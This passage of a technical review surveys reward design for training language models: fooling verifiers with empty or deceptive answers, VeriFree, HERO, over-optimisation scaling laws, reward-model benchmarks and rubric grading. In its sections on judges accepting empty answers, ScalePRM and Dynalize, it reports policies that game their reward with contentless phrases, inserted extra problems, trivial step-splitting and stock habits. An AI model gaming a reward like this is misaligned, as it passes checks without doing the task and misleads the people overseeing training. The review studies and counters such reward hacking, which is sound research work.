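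Huang and colleagues had better results with xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1 per cent of the deceptive answers of each main kind. In a training run with xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning makes the verdict easier for a deceptive answer to influence.

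### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure when one of their training runs collapsed, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and often consisted of a phrase that announced a solution without giving one. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarded these responses even though it had been given the reference answer.

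The researchers then gave several judges ten responses with no content, some of them only a punctuation mark, so any acceptance was a false positive. On exam questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these responses 66.2 per cent of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4 per cent and GPT-4o 10.4 per cent. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 averaged under 1 per cent, but o1 accepted one phrase 10.8 per cent of the time on a second set of questions. Asking judges to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several judgements, did not reliably reduce false positives.

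Zhao and colleagues propose fixing this by training the judge on examples of the problem. They added 20,000 examples, all labelled incorrect, to 160,000 graded responses. Each added example was the first sentence of a worked solution, which typically restates the task without making progress. Judges fine-tuned on the combined data almost never accepted the ten test responses, none of which had appeared in the added examples. The highest acceptance rates, on one set of questions, were around 5 per cent. The training did not make the smaller judge reject good answers indiscriminately. Its kappa with human verdicts on 500 responses was 0.90.

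This is good evidence that the added examples help against one kind of empty answer. But the added examples and the test responses both imitate the start of a solution. Zhao and colleagues leave to future research phrases from later in the reasoning, such as claims to have checked the work. A policy can also try far more than the ten test responses during training.

Zhao and colleagues found that larger judges were often easier to fool, whereas Huang and colleagues found them generally harder to fool. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2 per cent of Huang's deceptive answers on average. Different prompts may explain part of this disagreement. Removing the question from the judge's prompt greatly reduced the errors in Zhao's tests, and Huang's basic prompt for general models left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. *VerifyBench* (2025), a test built from 4,000 expert-level questions,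 reports a trade-off in choosing a verifier, because specialised ones lack flexibility and general ones can be inconsistent.

### Training a grader on reference answers

Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded responses from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, in which Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter grader to compare answers with references across many subjects, without paying experts to label responses. Su's team translated the questions into English from two Chinese collections. One held school mathematics problems whose reference answers averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the level, compared with one word in GSM8K. The other held multiple-choice college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. The team removed the wrong options so that a model had to write its own answer.

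To train the grader, Su and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. They saved each response with the judge's verdict, which gave them 160,000 examples. They then fine-tuned the smaller model to predict the verdicts. The responses came from a policy that was still training, so they included the messy formats a grader has to handle. The team didn't use these questions in the later experiments.

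The grader reads the question, the reference answer and the last step of the response, then outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. A binary reward uses that output as it stands. The soft reward uses the grader's confidence instead:

- if the grader outputs 1, the reward is the probability it gave to 1
- if the grader outputs 0, the reward is 1 minus the probability it gave to 0

When the grader is likely to output only 0 or 1, the soft reward in both cases is the probability of a match. A clear paraphrase might earn 0.95 and a vague answer 0.55, while a binary reward could give both 1. The soft reward lets training favour the clearer answer if the grader's confidence tracks correctness.

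The policy in the main experiments was Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions from each collection. Su and colleagues used a KL penalty to limit the effect of the grader's errors. The table shows accuracy with REINFORCE, the simplest of the three training algorithms they tried:

| Training | Mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Imitating reference answers | 45.7 | 23.1 |
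| Rule, binary reward | 57.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge, binary reward | 62.7 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge, soft reward | 62.3 | 30.3 |
| 7B grader, binary reward | 62.5 | 27.3 |
| 7B grader, soft reward | 62.2 | 31.2 |

The small grader did about as well as the 72-billion-parameter judge. Soft rewards made almost no difference in mathematics, where the judges were probably close to certain. In the college subjects, soft rewards with the small grader added 3.9 points under one algorithm and 1.9 under a second, but gave no benefit under a third.

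More data widened the gap between the grader and the rule. As training questions increased from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy in the college subjects rose from 30.8 to 35.0 per cent with the grader and fell from 26.2 to 16.9 per cent with the rule. This crude rule only checked whether the reference text appeared in the response. With one of Huang's better rule-based verifiers, accuracy might not have fallen so soon, though the verifier would still have missed most paraphrases.

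In the version of their paper presented at a computational linguistics conference in 2026, Su and colleagues highlight their 7-billion-parameter model's 8.6-point lead over Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times its size. Their model scored 31.2 per cent, while the larger model scored 22.6 per cent without training on these exams. Simply imitating the reference answers had already brought the smaller model to 23.1 per cent, so familiarity with the exams accounts for some of the lead.

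The scores also depend on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B graded the final tests and had also supplied the grader's training labels, so a consistent mistake could have raised both the reward and the test score. Its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's (kappa above 0.86), but that check used ordinary answers, not answers that a policy had optimized for a high grade. When Zhao and colleagues tested Su's grader on empty answers, it accepted almost none on the exam questions, but on a different set of questions it accepted some of them more than 10 per cent of the time.

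### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, propose VeriFree, which rewards reasoning according to how probable it makes the reference answer, without judging whether the policy's own answer is correct. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer. The training program then replaces that answer with the reference and measures the probability the policy assigns to it. This takes one additional pass through the policy and no second model.

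The reward has the same average as an exact-match check. Split a response into its reasoning, z, and its final answer, y, and write a for the reference answer. The check pays 1 if y equals a and 0 otherwise. For a given piece of reasoning, its expected payment is a sum over every possible answer:

Σ π(y | x, z) × (1 if y = a, otherwise 0) = π(a | x, z)

All the terms are zero except the one for the reference answer, so the sum equals the probability of that answer. This holds for every piece of reasoning, so it also holds for the average over all of them. VeriFree and the exact-match check therefore have the same objective as long as only one text counts as correct.

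VeriFree's reward is less noisy, however. Suppose that after some piece of reasoning the policy has a 0.2 chance of writing the reference answer. The check gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. VeriFree always gives 0.2, so its variance is zero. VeriFree's reward still varies when the reasoning does. If half of the policy's attempts give the reference answer a probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.6, the variance is 0.24 for the check and 0.04 for VeriFree. The difference of 0.20 comes from sampling the final answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of a single-sample update is also never higher with VeriFree than with the check.

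VeriFree's update makes the reasoning more probable and trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning. It weights both parts by the probability of the reference answer. Two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO, always gave the second part full weight. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that concludes there are 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. Full weight would train the policy to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7. VeriFree gives this case very little weight because the policy is unlikely to write 6 after such reasoning. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar idea and treats the policy's probability of a correct free-form answer as a measure of its reasoning.

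To test VeriFree, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many fields. The baseline used a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on the same data. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are multiple-choice tests that cover many academic subjects:

| Model | Test | No training | Verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 1.7B | SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
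| 4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 4B | SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 8B | SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree matched or slightly beat training with the verifier, without having to run one. The 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score in law rose from 31.4 to 37.3 with VeriFree and to 35.4 with the verifier. In health, training with the verifier led to a slightly higher score, 64.9 compared with 64.3. These tests show that the training improved knowledge and reasoning in such fields, but they provide little evidence about whether the model writes better free-form answers, because every question was multiple-choice.

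The equality does not hold when the correct answer can be written in several ways. A verifier that accepts all of them gives an expected reward equal to their combined probability, while VeriFree uses only the probability of the wording in the dataset. Suppose the reference answer is 8/5, and sound reasoning leads the policy to write 1.6 80% of the time and 8/5 the other 20%. An ideal verifier would give a reward of 1 every time, but VeriFree would give 0.2. Flawed reasoning that happened to end in 8/5 half the time would get 0.5, so VeriFree would reward it more than the sound reasoning.

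Zhou and colleagues used a stronger model to collect alternative correct answers to 12,000 mathematics problems, then trained the smallest Qwen3 model with and without them. The alternatives improved scores only slightly. However, mathematical answers usually have a handful of equivalent forms, and a diagnosis or a legal holding can have many more.

Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53 and a fifty-token answer has a probability of 0.005. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens, so their results apply to fields such as law and medicine only where the answer is a short phrase.

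### Ranking answers within the verifier's verdict

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) present HERO, a method that keeps a rule-based verifier and adds a learned reward model to distinguish between answers with the same verdict. They combined the two because of a test on 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check. The best of three rule-based verifiers accepted 68.4 per cent of correct responses and no wrong ones. A reward model trained for mathematics, with a low threshold for acceptance, accepted 91.7 per cent of correct responses but also 46.4 per cent of wrong ones.

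HERO first sorts the sampled answers to a question into those that the rule accepts and those that it rejects. It then rescales the reward model's scores separately in each group:

- rejected answers receive rewards from −α to +α
- accepted answers receive rewards from 1 − β to 1 + β

Here α and β set the width of each range, and this α is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The lowest-scoring answer in a group gets the bottom of its range, the highest gets the top, and the others fall in between in proportion to their scores. Suppose α and β are both 0.05. Three rejected answers with reward-model scores of 2, 4 and 6 receive −0.05, 0 and +0.05, and two accepted answers with scores of 3 and 7 receive 0.95 and 1.05. The rejected answer that scored 6 still receives much less than the accepted one that scored 3, so with narrow ranges the reward model's scores cannot lift a rejected answer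 above an accepted one.

The reward model matters most when the rule gives every answer in a group the same score. With a binary reward, GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, but HERO still gives the answers different rewards. If all eight answers are wrong, the policy can learn from the one that came closest. If the rule rejected a correct answer because of its format, the reward model may score it above the others. But if the rule accepted another answer in the group, the rejected answer's reward stays near zero, and HERO does little to correct the false negative.

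HERO also multiplies each question's rewards by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the reward model's scores vary more. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this weight, so it affects training only if the update omits that division. In a group where every answer was rejected, the division would also cancel α, and even small differences in reward would produce a full-sized update.

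Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems that rules could check easily and, separately, on 2,000 that they could not. Both runs started from a model with some supervised training. The researchers tested the results on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two with harder ones, which GPT-4o graded:

| Training problems | Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
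| None | Starting model | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to check | Rule | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Rule | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO's advantage was largest when the training problems were easy to check and the rule was reliable. On problems that were hard to check, the rule rejected most answers, so HERO had to rely more on the reward model. It still beat the better alternative, but by less than 3 points. Training on those problems with the rule alone left the model slightly below its starting score on the easy tests. HERO also had the best averages with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model.

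Further tests with the easily checked training problems suggest that most of the benefit comes from ranking rejected answers. Accuracy on the 250 hard-to-check problems was 62.2 per cent with no ranking, 65.2 with ranking among accepted answers only, 68.4 among rejected answers only and 73.2 with both. With only one response per problem, chance could produce a difference of several points, so the gain from using both is more convincing than the order of the two partial versions. Widening the ranges from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the score from 73.2 to 68.6. A mixture of easily checked and hard-to-check training problems did better with a width of 0.1, probably because the rule rejected more answers and left more for the reward model to rank.

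All of these experiments were in mathematics, where the answers the rule accepted were almost always correct. In medicine or law, HERO would need a model-based verifier in place of the rule, and an empty answer that the verifier wrongly accepted would start with a reward of at least 1 − β.

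## What happens when a learned reward is optimised too far

HERO keeps the reward model's scores within narrow ranges around a verifier's verdict. A short story or a counselling reply has no such verdict, so the learned score is often the main reward. Training a policy against this score usually improves its responses at first. Later, the score may keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training because of this risk.

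Finding the turning point requires measuring true quality at many stages of training, and collecting that many human judgements is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They treated its score as the true quality, trained smaller "proxy" reward models to imitate its choices, and optimised responses against the proxies.

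### The gold and proxy experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held back a tenth for testing.

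Gao and colleagues optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. Reinforcement learning with PPO updates the policy to raise the proxy score. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. They then rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the variance was 1.

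One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The response that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring out of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the proxy's highest-scoring response out of 30,000 had a good gold score again, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

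Gao and colleagues fitted these curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α′ − β′d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α′ − β′ log d)

The coefficients α′ and β′ differ for each method and proxy. They are unrelated to α, the weight of the KL penalty. In both formulas, α′ represents the gain from optimisation and β′ the loss that builds up as the policy moves away from its starting point.

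For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of d corresponds to a number of samples. With α′ = 0.8 and β′ = 0.2, the curve gives:

| d | Samples, n | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | about 150 | 0.8 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.6 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α′/(2β′) = 2 and falls back to its starting value at d = 4. Best-of-n sampling over-optimises slowly in this example because d grows slowly with n.

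For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α′/β′ − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Distances for the two methods are not comparable, however, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach the same proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

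Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training because it implies an infinite slope at d = 0. It has held up in other settings, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

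Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline alone. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected gold score 1 point above average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

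### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α′ was nearly the same for all proxy sizes and β′ fell steadily as the proxy grew. The early gains were therefore similar, but larger proxies lost less of them later.

More comparisons also helped, although the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped far less than adding new data. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-back comparisons. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000.

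Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not over-optimise more. Their 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses and gained less from training than their 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tried only these two sizes, and warn that their curves might not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

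In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) re-examined the effect of data using newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

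This peak rose roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A formula in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth was slow. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

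Aouad and colleagues also derive the formula from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The achievable gain is then roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence or log M, whichever is smaller. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 25 per cent. That hundredfold increase in data justifies raising the KL divergence by about 4.6 (log 100), and going further risks over-optimisation. Their experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so they did not test the formula on a policy in training.

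Both studies assume the gold model is always right. In practice, people's labels can favour the wrong behaviour, and a proxy that matched them perfectly would reproduce those errors.

### A small average error can still lead to a poor policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on held-out comparisons. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove that for any nonzero average error, however small, there are data distributions for which a reward model with that error leads to a policy that performs far worse than the best one. As with Huang's fine-tuned verifier, errors on rare responses barely affect the average but can come to dominate training.

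Suppose a policy gives three kinds of response to a prompt. Sound answers make up 49.9 per cent and are worth 1. Vague answers make up 50 per cent and are worth 0, as are the remaining 0.1 per cent, which are apologies that don't answer the question. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives apologies a score of 5. Its average error is only 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, and it puts about one random pair in a thousand in the wrong order. A test set of a few hundred pairs could easily contain none of these misordered pairs. Yet the policy that maximises the learned reward only apologises, so its true value is 0 when it could have been 1.

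*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed.

A KL penalty makes the shift to apologies more costly. Applying the reweighting formula from the derivation of DPO to the example gives:

| KL weight α | Apologies (per cent) | Average learned score | Average true value |
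|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.05 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 84.0 | 4.34 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned score keeps rising while the true value rises and then falls, as in Gao's experiment. A penalty weight near 1 is about the best choice here, but it also limits the shift towards sound answers. With a correct reward model, a weight of 0.5 would be safe and raise the true value to 0.88.

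The right weight also depends on the size of an error that nobody has found yet. If apologies scored 10 instead of 5, a weight of 1 would produce 92 per cent apologies. Errors on rare responses are little safer. Moving all of the policy's probability to a response that starts at probability p incurs a penalty of α × log(1/p), which is 6.9α for one response in a thousand and only 13.8α for one in a million. If apologies made up one response in a million and scored 18.4, the average error would be below 0.00002, but a policy trained with a weight of 1 would still apologise 98 per cent of the time.

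The loss from optimising a learned reward can be bounded when the data distribution covers every possible response. If each response has a probability of at least q in the data and the learned reward has an average error of ε, no single score is off by more than ε/q. The policy that maximises the learned reward then falls short of the best one by at most 2ε/q. For language models, q is so small that this bound is almost useless, since most possible responses will never appear in any dataset.

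Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They add that this finding may depend on their training settings.

### Whether benchmarks predict the trained policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, meaning the share of comparisons in which the model scores the better response higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with the reward model. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

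*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark to improve on this, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several equally good answers.

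Benchmark scores predicted best-of-n results well. When 113 reward models were used to choose among 16 responses per prompt on seven other tests, the correlation between benchmark score and average test score was 0.87. The researchers then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO, beginning from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved on the same preference data.

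Some reward models with high benchmark scores barely improved the policy. These had started from a different model than the policy, for example a version of Llama with different later training. Performance also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy, instead of using the finished reward model. The paper reports the best checkpoint of each run, so its results provide little evidence of how soon a policy starts to decline.

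*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for the gap between the two uses. Best-of-n sampling needs only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If one reward model scores two equally likely responses 0.51 and 0.49, their advantages are only ±0.01, compared with ±0.5 if another model scores them 1 and 0. The two models are equally accurate, but the first gives the policy a much weaker training signal.

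Razin and colleagues prove that when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, training must be slow, however accurate the reward model is. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by a thousand multiplies the bound by ten. The variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so a reward model that works well for training one policy may work poorly for another.

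They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with an existing reward model as the ground truth. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also made a version of the ground truth that kept every ranking but squeezed the scores together. The table shows three of the proxies, the squeezed version and the ground truth itself:

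| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. A proxy even did better than the ground truth in the first couple of passes through the prompts. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ with other reward models. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain,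 with a correlation of 0.94.

High reward variance helps mainly in short runs. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Proxies with low accuracy on the policy's own responses tended to cause reward hacking, even if they were accurate on the public dataset. In another experiment, which used ready-made reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but no matching rise in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

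More recent benchmarks have had mixed success at predicting policy performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, compared its ranking of reward models with the ranking of the resulting policies. The rank correlation was low, at 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-n sampling, though two other personalised benchmarks reached at most 0.14 and 0.09. *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy alone only weakly predicted the trained policy's performance, while a score that also checked the reasoning behind the verdict correlated at 0.947 with performance on one dataset. This suggests that a reward model that picks the right response for the wrong reason is likely to fail on new responses.

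### Ensembles, fresh labels and penalties

An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models score the empty apology at 5, 0.2 and −0.1. Their mean is 1.7, which still beats a sound answer's score of 1, but taking the lowest score puts the apology below the sound answer. Neither method helps if all three models learned the same fault from the same data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in a setup like Gao's and found a benefit, though later researchers have called the improvement limited.

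Another remedy is to collect fresh labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated from their curve that if a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is β′ × d × log k higher than with a single round. Going from 4 rounds to 16 therefore only doubles the benefit. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round. Retraining does not remove the losses from ordinary noise.

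Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the procedure for four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. The researchers compared ways of combining the data, the reward models and the policies from different rounds, and repeated nearly every combination with eight random seeds.

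Over-optimisation decreased as the reward models improved, but most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best by a wide margin. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most reliable, because policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. A small amount of over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every setup, including those that averaged the reward models' scores or used the lowest score. The models were very small, so the size of these effects may differ in current systems.

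Policies can also learn to exploit generative reward models. *ScalePRM* (2025) used one to grade mathematical reasoning and found three kinds of exploitation. In the first, the policy added a second problem to its response and the reward model graded that problem instead. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy on test questions was close to zero. In the second, part of the reward was the share of correct steps, and the policy split simple operations into many trivial steps to raise that share. In the third, the reward was the overall result divided by the number of steps, and the policy put its whole solution into a single step.

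These failures depended on how the reward used the model's judgements. In the same research, training with another version of the generative reward model led to better results on competition mathematics than training on verified answers. Written judgements can therefore be a useful reward, but they do not by themselves prevent reward hacking.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, show that the problem persists in current models. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, separately, on creative writing. The counselling reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the writing reward model on readers' preferences between stories. They measured quality with external benchmarks.

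Baldo and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method they call Dynalize. Every five steps, a large language model searches 32 recent responses and their reward-model scores for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. The list resembles a rubric of things to avoid, and the reward model still supplies the main score.

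| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward-model score kept rising while the benchmark score fell from its peak. About 60 per cent of counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit does much harm in a single response, so a reward model that scores responses one at a time is unlikely to penalise it. Similar patterns spread to the language model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score.

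Dynalize reached a higher peak in both tasks and declined less afterwards, but it did not fully stop the decline. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found, but reward hacking still occurred, and Dynalize again did better than the reward model alone. Dynalize can penalise only habits that the language model detects. The counselling results also depend on private data and a proprietary reward model, so others would find them difficult to check.

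## Grading by rubric and how models exploit it

Dynalize added a list of faults to a reward that still came mainly from a learned reward model. In rubric-based training, the whole reward comes from a judge model's score against the rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing and sort grading schemes by how finely they divide quality. A holistic scheme gives one overall judgement, an analytic scheme scores dimensions such as accuracy and style separately, and an atomic scheme breaks quality into yes-or-no questions.

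### Turning criteria into a reward

For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones. Both models were given the reference answer as a substitute for an expert's guidance. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria that a judge had to be able to check without specialist knowledge. Each criterion was labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A Pitfall criterion covers a common or dangerous mistake and is worded so that a response meets it by avoiding the mistake.

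In explicit aggregation, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. A short rubric might grade three responses like this:

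| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suggests another painkiller to ask about | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Explains how the drugs interact | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoids telling the patient to stop warfarin | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Response B gives dangerous advice, but its reward is just 0.07 lower than that of A, whose only fault is that it doesn't suggest an alternative. Response C, which only tells the patient to ask a pharmacist, gets 0.31 for avoiding a mistake. The three rewards average 0.59. If the responses formed a GRPO group, the update would make B more probable because its reward is above that average.

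In implicit aggregation, the judge sees all the criteria with their labels and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge could give B a 2 because the advice to stop warfarin outweighs everything else. This avoids choosing numerical weights, but no one can see exactly how the judge combined the criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise, did worse because it missed what individual prompts required. In the version presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, they report relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond over a judge that gives a single score without a rubric. HealthBench is a set of 5,000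 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

The advantage over a judge that compares responses with a reference answer was smaller. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Single score | 23.9 |
| Single score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
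| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Adding either a rubric or a reference answer raised the single-score result by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. Part of the benefit of the best rubrics therefore comes from the reference answers they are based on.

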